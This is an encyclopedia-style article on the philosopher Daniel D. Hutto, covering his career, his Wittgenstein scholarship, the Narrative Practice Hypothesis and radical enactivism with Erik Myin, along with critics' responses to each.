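# Daniel D. Hutto: career and main works of a philosopher of mind

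## Education, the Hertfordshire years and the questions he took up

Daniel D. Hutto (born 1965) is an American philosopher of mind known for two ideas. The first, radical enactivism, which he developed with the philosopher Erik Myin, is that the most basic forms of mind do not represent the world. The second is that children learn to explain people's actions in terms of their beliefs and desires by taking part in storytelling. He has also written at length on Ludwig Wittgenstein. He worked at the University of Hertfordshire in England for twenty years before moving in 2013 to Australia, where he teaches at the University of Wollongong.

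Hutto grew up in New York and took his BA from Marist College, finishing the degree as a study-abroad student at St Andrews in Scotland. According to his profile at the University of Wollongong, he then went home to teach fourth grade in the Bronx for a year, which paid for an MPhil in logic and metaphysics back at St Andrews. He went on to a doctorate at the University of York. He was publishing by 1992 and joined the University of Hertfordshire in 1993. He led the philosophy unit there from 1999 to 2005 and became Professor of Philosophical Psychology in 2002.

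In a 2017 interview on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Hutto said he was proud of having introduced the first open sessions at the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society's conference, in 1998. These sessions let philosophers submit papers instead of waiting for an invitation to speak. Also in 1998, he and John Lippitt published a paper on Kierkegaard and Wittgenstein in the Aristotelian Society's proceedings. The University of Hertfordshire archive of his work from the 1990s also has papers on consciousness, on the philosopher Donald Davidson and on narrative and the self, and a 1996 collection on idealism that he edited with Paul Coates. For general readers, he wrote the series *Foundations of Analytical Philosophy* in the magazine *Philosophy Now*.

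Much of this work is about the problem of how a creature made of ordinary physical matter can have thoughts that are true or false. Hutto's later positions are hard to state without the specialized vocabulary of this problem.

### The terms of the debate

In *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* (1998), Hutto uses the example of Farah, who believes that her homework is due on 21 March. Her belief has *mental content*, which means that it presents the world as being a certain way and so is true or false. Hutto used the example to show that content involves more than the thing a belief is about. If 21 March is both tomorrow and the first day of spring, Farah will agree that her homework is due tomorrow but deny that it is due on the first day of spring, because she doesn't know that this is the same day. Philosophers call a mental state's being about something "intentionality", and its sensitivity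 to how that thing is described "intensionality". Hutto came to think that animals have intentionality but not intensionality.

A *mental representation* is an inner state that carries content and that a creature uses to guide what it thinks or does. *Why Radical Enactivism is not Radical Enough* (van den Herik, 2014) describes the traditional view in cognitive science, on which a person sees a tomato as round and red by applying inner concepts of roundness and redness to what comes in through the eyes. Actions based on that representation will work only if the tomato really is round and red. To be a representation, a state must carry content and, as Hutto stressed in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?* (2013), other parts of the system must also use it because of what it indicates about the world.

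*Naturalism* is the demand that an account of the mind fit with what exists according to the natural sciences. Hutto's discussion of lungs in *Knowing what?* (2005) illustrates what this would involve. A diseased lung is not doing what it ought to do. Biology can explain this "ought", even though it looks out of place in a world of physics. A lung's function is to produce the effects that earlier lungs produced to their owners' benefit, and a lung that doesn't produce them has failed. This explanation doesn't require the lung to know anything. A naturalist about content hopes to explain the truth and falsity of beliefs in equally unmysterious terms.

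*Folk psychology* is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and reasons. In *Folk psychological narratives* (2008), Hutto gives the example of Jane, who arrives late to a meeting and explains that she thought it was in a different room. Her colleagues understand at once, because her desire to be on time and her false belief about the room together explain her lateness. Eliminativist philosophers expect a mature science of the brain to do away with talk of beliefs and desires altogether.

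*Enactivism* is a family of views on which cognition consists in an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch proposed it in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) as an alternative to the view that the mind is a computer working on inner symbols. On the computer view, perception supplies the input, thinking processes it, and movement is the output. Enactivists instead describe a loop in which an animal's movements change what it senses, and what it senses guides its next movement.

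Hutto's everyday examples of skilled action are tying one's shoes and riding a bike. People who can do these things usually can't state the rules they follow, and he thinks this is because there are no such rules. He took the supporting argument from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who made it in 1949. If skilled action required consulting a rule, knowing when and how to apply that rule would require consulting another, and so on without end. A cyclist can still ride well or badly, so a performance can succeed or fail even when nothing in it is true or false. Hutto's later account of basic minds relies heavily on that possibility.

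### Respecting science, rejecting physicalism

On his Wollongong profile, Hutto describes his research as a sustained attempt to understand human nature in a way that respects natural science but rejects "the impersonal metaphysics of contemporary naturalism". The best guide to what he means is his early papers, in which he criticizes physicalism, the doctrine that everything real is physical.

*The reign of Prince Auto* (1992) takes its title from a joke name for the "principle of autonomy", which commits physicalists to mechanical explanations of human behaviour. Hutto argued that physicalists of every kind have much too narrow an idea of what a scientific explanation can be. He blamed a metaphysical picture that has dominated philosophy since at least Descartes, and thought psychology would do better without it. His objection was to a philosophical thesis about science, so he did not need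 to dispute any scientific finding.

Three years later, in *The mindlessness of computationism* (1995), he turned to the computer model of the mind. He accepted that cognitive scientists mean the model literally, and that one can truly describe a brain as a device that processes information. But he objected that this sense of "information" is too thin. He argued that any account of information rich enough to capture what we regard as essential to minds would force us to give up the idea that the mind is a computer.

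*The presence of mind* (1999) is the fullest statement of Hutto's early position. In it, he argued that the best theory of content open to a naturalist covers only the simple kind that animals have. Human beliefs have propositional content, the kind that a sentence can express. To understand that kind, we have to rely on what Davidson called radical interpretation, which means working out what people mean and what they believe at the same time, by finding a reasonable pattern in what they say and do. Hutto held that radical interpretation is at odds with physicalism. Scientific theories consist of propositions, so if he was right, cognitive science cannot give a naturalistic explanation of scientific theorising, including its own. He concluded that cognitive science alone cannot explain the nature of our minds, and that eliminativism is incoherent, presumably because eliminativists need beliefs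 and theories to argue that there are no beliefs.

The argument's weak point is its premise about what naturalists can achieve. A naturalist with a working theory of propositional content could accept everything Hutto said about animals and still reject his conclusion about science. Hutto predicted that research would probably not produce such a theory, and he has maintained that prediction.

### What he used to think about animal minds

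In the APA interview, Hutto said that he "once held complete opposing views" to his present ones, as evidence that he keeps an open mind. He didn't say which views, but the best candidate in print is the account of animal minds in *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity*. He probably didn't mean his views on physicalism or the computer model, since he was already attacking both in his earliest papers.

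That paper addressed a dispute between Gareth Evans and John McDowell. Evans had argued that perception represents the world as being a certain way before the perceiver makes any judgement, and without the use of concepts. McDowell answered that concepts are at work in experience from the start, and that Evans had kept the ordinary notion of content while removing the word "conceptual". Hutto sided with Evans but thought McDowell's objection was sound. An explanation of where concepts come from can't begin with states that are already true or false, because that assumes what it is meant to explain. But if nothing would count as such a state being correct, it is doubtful that it has content at all. Hutto insisted in 1998 that even the most basic states do have correctness conditions, so he needed a kind of correctness that falls short of truth.

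He found it in evolution, through the work of the American philosopher Ruth Millikan. On her theory, biosemantics, the content of a signal depends on its function, which in turn depends on what earlier signals of that type did that helped them proliferate. A bee's dance maps the location of nectar, and its function is to send the watching bees there. A thing's function does not depend on how often it succeeds. A sperm's tail has the function of reaching an egg, even though very few sperm ever do.

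The test case in this literature is the frog, which shoots out its tongue at flies but also at other small, dark, moving things. Jerry Fodor, the best-known critic of such theories, objected that natural selection cannot settle whether the frog's inner state is about flies or about black dots. Nearly all the black dots were flies where frogs evolved, so a frog that snapped at either got fed. Hutto conceded that the choice of description made no difference to selection itself, but replied that we still have to explain why the mechanism spread. It spread because it fed frogs, and what fed them was flies rather than black dots as such. On this view, the frog ought to catch flies, and it makes a mistake when it snaps at something else.

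Millikan also treated states like the frog's as true or false. Hutto did not, which is why he called his own version "modest". The frog does not mistakenly *classify* a dot as a fly, because it classifies nothing. We can ask Farah which descriptions of the day she accepts, but we cannot ask a frog anything equivalent. Its state therefore has content, and can be correct or incorrect, without being true or false.

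Hutto adopted Davidson's view that children acquire the concept of truth with language. A child who is learning the word "table" responds to tables much as the teacher does. The child can think of the table as a thing in a shared world, about which either of them might be wrong, only after noticing that the teacher's responses resemble its own. Hutto cited the false-belief task as evidence that this understanding comes late. Children watch an experimenter move some biscuits while a puppet called Maxi is away, and most three-year-olds have trouble grasping that Maxi will come back with a belief they know to be false. Hutto also quoted a psychologist's observation that children hear talk about thoughts and feelings in the stories adults read to them. He mentioned this only in passing in 1998, but by 2008 he had written a book on the subject.

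By 2013 he no longer accepted content at the basic level of mind. *Why believe in contentless beliefs?* discusses a dog that chases a cat up a tree and keeps barking after the cat has slipped away. We naturally say that the dog believes there is a cat in the tree. But nothing in its behaviour settles whether it would have had a different belief if it had chased a squirrel, or whether it only ever thinks that something chaseable is up there. Hutto concluded that the dog has a belief about its situation, but that the belief has no content. In *Radicalizing enactivism*, Hutto and Myin (2013) made the same claim about basic minds in general.

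The two positions are closer than "complete opposing views" suggests. The frog of 1998 already had no true or false states. *Cognition without representation?* (1999), which came out of a conference in Vienna in May 1997, already held that the basic kind of content is "not properly representational". Van den Herik finds contentless basic cognition in the books of 1999 and 2000, but that seems to read the later vocabulary back into them, since Hutto still wrote of "intentional, but nonconceptual, content" in his abstract for *The presence of mind*. Part of the shift is Hutto's decision in 2013 to reserve the word "content" for states like Farah's belief, which are sensitive to description. On that usage, the frog never had any content.

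The rest looks like a real change of mind. In 1998 Hutto thought that a biological function gives an animal's inner state a standard of correctness, and that such a standard is enough for content. He later still accepted that inner states have functions and can fail to perform them, but denied that this is enough for content. He still respects the theory he abandoned. In the APA interview, he named Millikan as his favourite philosopher, saying she "came closest to naturalizing content". Asked what he would want to learn from a crystal ball, he said he was tempted to ask whether anyone will ever naturalize content.

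## From Wittgenstein to stories: the books of 2003 to 2008

*Wittgenstein and the End of Philosophy* is about what Wittgenstein thought philosophy could achieve, and *Folk psychological narratives* is about how children learn to understand reasons. Hutto took much the same approach to both, though the subjects look unrelated. He thought that concepts get their meaning from what people do together, so a philosopher should look at a practice before assuming there is a theory behind it.

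He had been drawing on Wittgenstein for years. In *Consciousness demystified* (1995), he used Wittgenstein to criticise Daniel Dennett's work on consciousness. In *A Cause for Concern* (1999), he asked whether a person's reasons for acting also cause the action. The closest forerunner of the 2003 book was *Making sense of nonsense* (1998), a paper on Kierkegaard and Wittgenstein written with Lippitt. In it, they opposed Cora Diamond and James Conant, who hold that all nonsense is of one kind and conveys nothing.

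### Neither theory nor therapy

That dispute comes from the end of Wittgenstein's first book, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, a series of numbered remarks on logic, language and the world. In remark 6.54, Wittgenstein says that anyone who understands him will finally recognise his remarks as nonsense and throw them away, like a ladder after climbing it. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, published after his death, he says that philosophers must not advance theories and must describe rather than explain. Yet both books seem to contain many philosophical claims.

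Wittgenstein denied that he was putting forward theories. On a "theoretical" reading, he had them anyway, including a theory in the *Tractatus* of how sentences picture facts and a theory in the *Investigations* that the meaning of a word is its use. On a "therapeutic" reading, his remarks contain no doctrine and are meant to help readers who are stuck on a philosophical problem until it no longer troubles them. Diamond, Conant and others who read the *Tractatus* this way call their reading "resolute" because they refuse to treat the book's nonsense as a hint at truths that can't be put into words.

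In *Wittgenstein and the End of Philosophy*, Hutto (2003) rejected both readings and argued that Wittgenstein, throughout his career, regarded clarification as the true end of philosophy.

The last chapter is called "Description Alone", and Hutto explained the idea in a short paper with nearly the same title, *'Description Alone' and the Future of Philosophy*. In the *Tractatus*, logical form determines what can be said meaningfully, and no sentence can state it, because a sentence can't represent both a situation and its own means of representing it. Hutto argued that in the later work "forms of life", the shared activities in which words have their uses, also set the limits of sense, and no theory can state them. But Wittgenstein had thought of logical form as fixed, whereas practices change. Nobody ever drew a boundary around the concept of a game, for example. We can draw one for a special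 purpose, but people used the word well without it. A philosopher therefore can't work out in advance what will make sense. The job is to describe how people use words in particular cases and to notice when someone has slipped into nonsense.

Hutto defended this modest job against two philosophers who wanted philosophy to do more. Paul Churchland holds that we learn what is real from our best scientific theories, so philosophy should help to improve our concepts by the standards of science. Robert Brandom wants a theory of the commitments people take on when they speak. Hutto conceded that work like Brandom's could expose contradictions in our thinking. But he argued that neither man can justify his starting point, Churchland's commitment to science or Brandom's to rationality, from outside it, so neither can say with authority how our concepts should develop.

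The subtitle of *Wittgenstein and the End of Philosophy: Neither Theory nor Therapy* seems slightly overstated, because Hutto himself calls Wittgenstein's task "therapeutic" in the paper. The publisher's description of the book makes the narrower claim that philosophy is not "purely therapeutic". Hutto seems to disagree with readers who think that Wittgenstein was only curing confusion and that his descriptions have no value beyond the cure.

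Rupert Read (2006), in *A no-theory?*, attacked Hutto's reading of Wittgenstein from the therapeutic side. His title suggests the charge that Hutto's Wittgenstein, who is supposed to have no theory, has one after all. The charge is hard to answer because Hutto claims in his short paper that forms of life set the limits of sense and lie beyond explanation. This is a very general claim about language, and a therapeutic reader can fairly ask how it differs from a theory.

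Hutto added a chapter to the 2006 edition to answer Read and a joint critique by Read and Phil Hutchinson. He also replied to the joint critique in a journal article, *Misreadings, clarifications and reminders* (2006). According to Hutchinson (2006), in *Unsinnig*, Hutto's reply depended on distinguishing two senses of "nonsense". A remark that is nonsense in the weak sense states no fact but can still make something clear, while one that is nonsense in the strong sense is just nonsense. Hutto held that Wittgenstein, when he wrote 6.54, thought his remarks were nonsense only in the weak sense, and didn't realise that some were nonsense in the strong sense. One example is the metaphysical remark 2.021, that objects form the substance of the world. Hutto suspected that resolute readers had spotted this with the help of Wittgenstein's later work and then wrongly extended it to the whole book.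 Because Hutto distinguishes Wittgenstein's aim from what he achieved, a lapse into theory in the *Tractatus* need not count against the claim that its aim was clarification.

Hutchinson answered that Hutto had the history backwards. The resolute reading grew partly out of doubts that 2.021 is metaphysics at all. In the preface to the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein says that a limit to the expression of thought can be drawn only within language, and he would contradict himself if he then relied on objects outside language to fix that limit. Hutchinson compared the book to a drawing of a house by M. C. Escher. The drawing looks like a plan, but anyone who tries to build from it learns that it isn't one. A nonsensical remark can change a reader in the same way, without conveying any hidden insight.

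Hutchinson also complained that Hutto relied on conjecture about what Wittgenstein was thinking and gave 6.54 too little weight. He cited a 1919 letter in which Wittgenstein told a prospective publisher that the preface and the ending were the key to the *Tractatus*. The letter is a problem for Hutto, but it is also evidence about what Wittgenstein was thinking, so Hutchinson can't object to that kind of evidence in general. The Escher comparison shows that a resolute reader can do without the weak sense of "nonsense", but not that Wittgenstein did. Specialists outside the exchange took Hutto's book seriously. John Koethe, reviewing *Wittgenstein and the End of Philosophy* in *Mind*, called it "a helpful corrective to various current readings".

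### Two theories of how we understand each other

Many philosophers think of folk psychology as a theory, in which "belief" and "desire" work like "electron" and "gravity" in physics. Hutto thought this was a mistake Wittgenstein had warned against. Chess and cricket have rules, and a player has to know how the pieces or positions relate to one another, but that doesn't make either game a theory. In *Folk psychological narratives and the case of autism* (2003), he borrowed the psychologist Jerome Bruner's idea that folk psychology covers how people ought to behave as well as how they do. On this view, children learn from stories which explanations count as good reasons.

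In the 2008 book, Hutto argues against two rival accounts. Suppose a thirsty man believes there is water in the fridge downstairs, and a woman predicts he will go down. According to *theory theory*, she applies, probably without noticing, the general principle that people do what they think will get them what they want. According to *simulation theory*, she imagines being thirsty and having his belief, finds that she would go downstairs, and concludes that he will. Supporters of both accounts commonly hold that evolution built the necessary mechanisms into the human mind.

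In *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis* (2007), which sets out the book's main proposal, Hutto objected that both accounts take for granted what they should explain. Theory theorists assume that people have the principle, and simulation theorists assume that people's minds already work in accordance with it. Neither account explains how we adjust for the particular person we are trying to understand. Knowing that people act on their beliefs and desires does little to explain someone's puzzling behaviour unless we also know something about their character, history and circumstances.

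He also thought both camps overrate guesswork. OnFiction's *Folk Psychology and Narrative* (2009) retells an example from the book. Hutto's wife had booked his car into their local garage. They set off in two cars, with her in front, and she drove straight past the turning. He knew her well and knew the plan, but he couldn't make sense of what she was doing. She had thought the phone number he gave her belonged to their old garage in the next village. Hutto argued that neither theory nor simulation, nor the two together, could reliably have produced that explanation, and that the best way to find out why people did something is to ask them.

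The example is good evidence that guesses about reasons fail when we most need them, but weaker evidence against the two theories. Hutto understood immediately once he heard about the phone number. A theory theorist can say that he used the theory to do so, and that it had failed earlier only because he was missing a fact. Hutto still had to show that people get this understanding from somewhere else.

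### How stories teach reasons

The Narrative Practice Hypothesis is Hutto's account of how people come to understand actions in terms of beliefs and reasons. It starts with what infants can do without any grasp of either. In *Understanding others through primary interaction and narrative practice*, Gallagher and Hutto (2008) cite evidence that young infants can perceive what people are trying to do from their movements, gestures and faces. Hutto thinks adults still understand each other this way most of the time, helped by familiar social roles. For example, a customer can buy bread without wondering what the baker believes.

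By about the age of two, children understand that different people want different things, and can use this to predict what someone will do. If they know that a man likes yoghurt, they can guess what he will pick. But they can't yet understand that he eats it for breakfast because he wants to be healthy and believes that yoghurt will make him healthy.

They need the concept of belief for that, and Hutto thinks this concept depends on language. Children hear adults say that somebody thinks *that* the shop is open or *that* it will rain, and they learn to describe beliefs in the same way. Psychologists often treat passing the false-belief task, the test with Maxi and the biscuits, as the last step in acquiring a "theory of mind". Hutto replied that it tests only for an understanding of false belief. A child could attribute beliefs with the simple rule that people believe what they sincerely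 say. He cited research in which five-year-olds with a simple grasp of false belief failed to use it to draw conclusions about their own and other people's perspectives, which he compared to having ingredients without the instructions for mixing them.

Stories provide the instructions, and Hutto's example is "Little Red Riding Hood", as summarised by the psychologist Angeline Lillard. The girl hears that her grandmother is sick. She wants to make her feel better and thinks a basket of treats will help, so she carries one through the woods. At the house she sees the wolf in bed but believes it is her grandmother, so she doesn't run. When she realises her mistake, she is frightened and runs away, because she knows wolves hurt people. The wolf chases her because he wants to eat her.

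The tale shows a desire and a belief combining to produce an action. It also shows what happens when a belief is false, and how a new belief brings a new emotion and a new action. Hutto suggested replacing the mental verbs in the summary with meaningless symbols to see that the pattern is still there. A child doesn't have to infer the pattern from scattered clues, because the example already lays it out. He pointed out that simple neural networks can learn grammatical patterns from examples, and those are more complicated than this one.

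Adults do much of the teaching as they tell the story. They put on voices, fill in motives that the text leaves out and ask, "Why do you think she did that?" The child tries an answer and the adult corrects it. Children start with picture books that show objects, feelings and actions but no reasons, and most are hearing stories about people's reasons by three or four. They also learn to allow for differences between characters, such as a suspicious character drawing conclusions that a trusting one would not. Hutto insisted that children pick up a skill this way, much as they would any other practice, rather than extracting a set of rules.

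### Why Hutto denies that the ability is inherited

If children can learn to understand reasons from stories, there is less need for an inherited mechanism. Some philosophers have defended such a mechanism with an argument modelled on Noam Chomsky's about grammar, that children hear too little to learn something so complex so quickly. Hutto answered that nobody had worked the argument out for folk psychology. It seems plausible only if we imagine that children would have to learn by hearing their parents recite psychological principles, when in fact they hear plenty of stories and gossip about why people did things.

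He also doubted that natural selection would have favored the mechanism. He argued that our ancestors could cooperate without attributing beliefs to one another, and that guesses about other people's reasons are too unreliable to have been much use for prediction. He offered a deliberately mythical alternative, adapted from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In it, early humans with a complex language tell one another what they did and why, and a careful listener learns from these public accounts what a reason is. Hutto cited an estimate that language capable of narrative appeared only about 35,000 years ago. If that is right, understanding reasons is a recent cultural achievement. But the date is speculative, and he did not claim to know how people actually came to understand reasons.

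Some autistic people report learning explicit rules for working out what others think, but Hutto noted that they often remain awkward in company. He inferred that knowing the rules is different from having the ordinary skill. However, he admitted that their sense of estrangement has deeper roots, so these cases can't show that missing out on stories is why they lack the skill.

### The objections

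Gallagher and Hutto answered the objection that children who enjoy "Little Red Riding Hood" seem to know already why the girl sets out with her basket, and that if they do, the story can't be what teaches them about reasons. Their answer draws on the account of infancy above. To follow a first story, children need to respond to the characters with feeling and imagination, which they can do without a theory of mind. Hutto also allows that they already have some grasp of desire and belief. They don't yet understand how the two work together, but they can learn this gradually with an adult's help.

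This is a good answer about reasons, but it depends heavily on his claim that the concept of belief requires language. Pierre Jacob, in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, points to evidence that infants have basic mindreading abilities before they can speak. He was criticising Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith's comparison between learning to read minds and learning to read print, but the evidence matters just as much for Hutto. Hutto can say that the infants are responding to what people do, without attributing beliefs to them. It is hard to design an experiment to distinguish these two descriptions.

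Deborah Tollefsen, a philosopher at the University of Memphis, reviewed *Folk psychological narratives* favourably but found its account of child development thin. Hutto admitted that he had no precise data on how many such stories children hear. Tollefsen thought he was imagining ideal homes full of attentive adults, and doubted that most American children live in such homes. She found that the *Curious George* stories on her own children's bookshelf describe what the monkey does but almost never explain why, and rarely use words like "belief" and "desire". If children learn about reasons from an adult who asks why George climbed the tree, the adult is teaching them, not the story.

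Tollefsen's point applies to Hutto's own example, although one bookshelf is too small a sample to show how often children's books mention beliefs and desires. The verbs "wants", "thinks" and "believes" come from a summary that Lillard wrote for psychologists, and a child listening to the tale itself may hear far fewer of them. Hutto claims that the pattern is plain to see in the story, but that depends on how someone tells it.

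Hutto could accept this, since his hypothesis was always about storytelling as an activity and he counted casual conversation as part of it. But this makes the hypothesis less distinctive. If any talk about why people act will do, he is saying that children learn about reasons by talking about reasons with adults. That is still incompatible with an inherited theory of mind, but it no longer gives fairy tales a special place. The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe went further and questioned whether there is any well-defined folk-psychological skill to explain. Hutto replied to him in *Limited engagements and narrative extensions* (2008).

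Tollefsen also suspected that Hutto had changed the subject. If "theory of mind" means only the ability to attribute beliefs and desires, a defender of inherited mechanisms could accept his claims about stories without giving up their own view. In *The narrative practice hypothesis: clarifications and implications* (2008), Hutto maintained that his account does compete with theory theory and simulation theory, because they are also supposed to explain the core structure of our understanding of reasons.

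Cross-cultural evidence partly supports both theory theory and Hutto's hypothesis. According to *Narratives, culture, and folk psychology* (2016), storytelling about mental states correlates with differences between cultures in how children come to understand false belief, but doesn't seem to be the main cause. Learning words for mental states matters more, and theory theory probably explains that step better. Hutto's hypothesis better explains how people cope with the ambiguities of everyday life. The false-belief findings are weaker evidence against him than they might seem, because he never claimed that passing the false-belief task shows an understanding of reasons. A direct test would have to measure whether children who hear many stories about reasons explain actions better than children who hear few.

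### Stories and mental health

Hutto later applied the idea to adults in distress. In *A Reconciliation for the Future of Psychiatry* (2016), he responded to the philosopher of psychiatry Dominic Murphy, who had said little about which non-scientific forms of therapy might help patients. Hutto proposed a central role for narrative. People who revise the story of their past with someone else's help may see ways of living differently, and perfect accuracy matters less for this purpose. In *Re-authoring narrative therapy*, Hutto and Gallagher also argued that narrative therapy can help people manage their own well-being, but that its theory needs a philosophical update.

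The University of Wollongong scheduled a free two-day conference on narrative practices in mental health for 15 and 16 December 2025. Hutto (2025) announced in *Narrative Practices in Mental Health* that speakers would consider both the risks and the benefits of these practices, in settings ranging from addiction recovery to the use of chatbots as therapists. Gallagher was a keynote speaker, and Murphy was also on the programme.

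In 2026, Weinrabe and Murphy defended the medical model of mental illness with a metaphor of scaffolding and plumbing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Psychiatry*, a genuine mental illness, on the strong version of that model, is a destructive process in a biological system. In the metaphor, the brain's cognitive machinery is the plumbing, and a mental disorder is a harmful failure in it. Outside influences are the scaffolding, which helps install and shape the pipes.

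The Narrative Practice Hypothesis of 2008 fits this picture rather well, since it describes how storytelling helps build a skill in childhood. To resist the metaphor, Hutto also needed to claim that stories continue to make a difference after the skill is in place. Hutto and his co-authors (2026) made that claim, drawing on both radical enactivism and the earlier hypothesis. They argued that narrative practices affect people's present abilities and well-being. Their main example was addiction, where they argued that narrative practices can sustain the cycle or help break it, even when drug use has changed a person's brain considerably.

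Weinrabe and Murphy could agree and add that a new story works by altering the brain's plumbing. Hutto and his co-authors don't dispute that the brain is involved, but they deny that it is the only or main place where the disorder is found. A clinician will probably care more about how often a new story helps someone to stop using, and finding that out would take trials with patients.

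## Radical enactivism: the work with Erik Myin

Radical enactivism began as Hutto's proposal and grew into a joint programme with Myin, who works at the University of Antwerp. Hutto and Myin claim that basic minds lack content, and they apply this claim to perceiving, moving around and many kinds of remembering. They accept that content exists but think it comes only with certain social practices, which only humans have fully developed.

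### From Hutto's proposal to a joint programme

Hutto contrasted "radical" and "conservative" enactivism in the subtitle of *Knowing what?* (2005). The paper criticised the sensorimotor theory of Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, which holds that people perceive by using practical knowledge of how their movements change what they sense. O'Regan and Noë presented this knowledge as a skill, but Hutto thought they kept slipping into treating it as knowledge of facts. Menary's *Radical Enactivism* (2006) collected other philosophers' responses to a paper by Hutto, along with his replies. Myin co-wrote a chapter that began to rework the sensorimotor theory along radical lines.

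Myin and Hutto then wrote *Enacting is enough* (2009), a commentary on the philosopher Dave Ward. Ward had proposed that people experience a colour such as magenta because they implicitly know that they can tell it apart from other colours. Psychologists can chart this ability by asking people which shades look alike and placing similar shades close together in a "colour space". Myin and Hutto objected that such a chart only summarises the judgements of people who already see colours, so it can't explain how they come to see them. It might explain this if perceivers carried the chart in their heads, but Myin and Hutto found no evidence that they do. They concluded that seeing colours is simply using the ability to tell them apart.

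Hutto named radical enactivism and first stated the position, but he and Myin made the full case for it together in *Radicalizing Enactivism*. MIT Press published the book in 2013, although some reviewers date it to 2012. *Choice*, a review magazine for academic libraries, named it an Outstanding Academic Title, and it received an honourable mention at the PROSE Awards for scholarly publishing.

### The Hard Problem of Content

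The book's main argument starts from the premise that a state with content must have some condition under which it is correct. A naturalist has to explain what in nature sets that condition. Cognitive scientists usually appeal to information, which the senses supposedly pick up and the brain processes. But the only kind of information the natural sciences clearly recognise is covariance, a reliable correlation between two things.

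Tom Froese (2014), reviewing the book in *The Journal of Mind and Behavior*, illustrated covariance with tree rings. The number of rings in a trunk increases with the tree's age, so anyone who knows about the correlation can count the rings to work out the age. If an odd growing season gives an eighty-year-old tree an eighty-first ring, a forester who relies on the count and says the tree is eighty-one is mistaken. The correlation has failed in this case, but nothing in the tree is false, because the rings aren't claims about anything.

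Hutto and Myin think the same is true of a brain state that reliably occurs when a predator is near. The correlation lets a scientist predict when the state will occur, but as Tom Roberts (2013) put it in his review, it doesn't reveal what the state "says" or "means". If the state occurs when no predator is near, we can say that this is unusual, but we need more than the correlation to say that the state was *wrong*.

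This leaves defenders of content with two options. They can accept that information is only covariance, in which case it isn't content. Or they can give up on explaining content in other terms and treat it as a basic feature of nature, much as David Chalmers treats conscious experience. Hutto and Myin call the challenge of finding a better option the Hard Problem of Content, and conclude that we should stop attributing content to basic minds.

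The argument can't prove that no explanation will ever turn up, so its force depends on how well Hutto and Myin deal with the available theories. Roberts noticed that they left out an important one, Jerry Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence. Suppose cows trigger a certain state in a farmer, and so do horses on dark nights. For Fodor, the state means "cow" because horses wouldn't trigger it if cows didn't, while cows would trigger it even if horses didn't. Fodor was trying to explain error through causal relations alone. Roberts allowed that the book's objections might extend to Fodor's theory, but said Hutto and Myin had not shown that they did.

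### What they kept from Millikan

Hutto and Myin also examined theories based on biological function, such as Ruth Millikan's, which Hutto had once defended in a modest form. These look more promising, because a mechanism can fail to do what natural selection favoured it for doing. According to Roberts, Hutto and Myin split such theories into two ingredients, the correlation between a signal and something in the world, and the use that another part of the organism makes of the signal. A theory that relies on the correlation fails for the reason already given, while one that relies on the use has trouble explaining *how* the signal presents its object. The second problem is Fodor's old objection about flies and black dots, which Hutto and Myin now took to rule out content in the frog altogether.

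Hutto and Myin kept nearly everything else in Millikan's theory. They agree that evolution has shaped animals to respond to particular things, and that the responses can succeed or fail. They say the frog's response is directed at flies, and deny only that the frog thereby represents flies as being there. Since they had removed the semantics from Millikan's "teleosemantics", they called the result "teleosemiotics", a theory of how organisms respond to natural signs.

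A follower of Millikan might ask why the content of a frog's state has to be described as finely as that of a human belief. In 1998, Hutto himself thought it didn't. If it doesn't, the two sides agree about the frog and disagree about what to call its state. *Radicalizing Enactivism? Not Yet…*, a post on the *Brains* blog, makes this complaint and asks whether Hutto and Myin would be happier if scientists spoke of "schmepresentations".

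Hutto and Myin have argued that if "representation" means only an organism's response to correlated signals, then representationalists no longer disagree with their opponents. They returned to such weak notions of representation in *Deflating Deflationism about Mental Representation* (2020). Their argument seems fair, but whether the remaining dispute is verbal depends on how scientists use the word. If a neuroscientist explains a rat's wrong turn by saying that the map in its brain was inaccurate, the explanation relies on accuracy, which a correlation doesn't provide.

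In his 2017 APA interview, Hutto said that an answer to his crystal-ball question about content would "not settle too much" in his current disputes, though it would help him deal with certain objections. He didn't explain why, but presumably even a successful theory of content would leave open whether basic minds have any.

### How content arises

The first book said little about where human content comes from. *Evolving Enactivism* (2017) offered a "duplex" account, in which contentless and content-involving forms of cognition work together. On this account, people start with abilities to perceive, imitate and learn from one another, none of which involve content. Over time, groups develop shared ways of using public symbols, with norms for correct use. Once people can make claims and challenge and correct each other's, some of what they say and think can be true or false.

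Remembering is one of Hutto and Myin's main examples. Laura Nascimento (2018), reviewing *Evolving Enactivism*, describes a spectrum of abilities. At one end is remembering how to do something, which people share with other animals. A person who remembers how to cook a dish repeats a familiar pattern and adjusts it to an unfamiliar kitchen. This takes sensitivity to circumstances, so it is more than blind habit, but the cook doesn't need to represent any past occasion of cooking.

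An animal approaching a tree might also relive part of an earlier experience, such as a dog rushing out from behind that tree. Hutto and Myin's account allows for this without positing content, because the animal makes no claim about when the attack happened, or even that it happened in the past.

Autobiographical memory is at the other end, as when a woman recalls that she wore a green dress on her eighteenth birthday. Her memory can be false, since she may have worn the dress a year later. Hutto and Myin think children acquire autobiographical memory by learning to tell stories about their past with other people. Many psychologists would agree that such conversations improve children's memories, but Hutto and Myin make the stronger claim that children have no autobiographical memory until they have learned to narrate. This extends the approach of the Narrative Practice Hypothesis from understanding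 reasons to remembering one's life.

Nascimento reports that, on Hutto and Myin's view, brain activity helps keep an organism in touch with its surroundings and can do so without storing descriptions of them. Neuroscientists could still study what happens in the brain when someone remembers. They would only have to stop assuming that this activity has content.

### Whether language faces the same problem

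Several reviewers thought that Hutto and Myin had exempted language from their own test. Nikolai Alksnis (2016) accepted their arguments against content in basic minds but thought they counted equally against content in linguistic ones. Alksnis argued that learning to eat with a fork or chopsticks is a social practice that produces nothing true or false, so saying that content comes from social practices doesn't explain it. Alksnis added that if radical enactivists can ignore the Hard Problem when it suits them, everyone else can too. Roberts was also surprised that Hutto and Myin had said so little about language after demanding so much of other theories.

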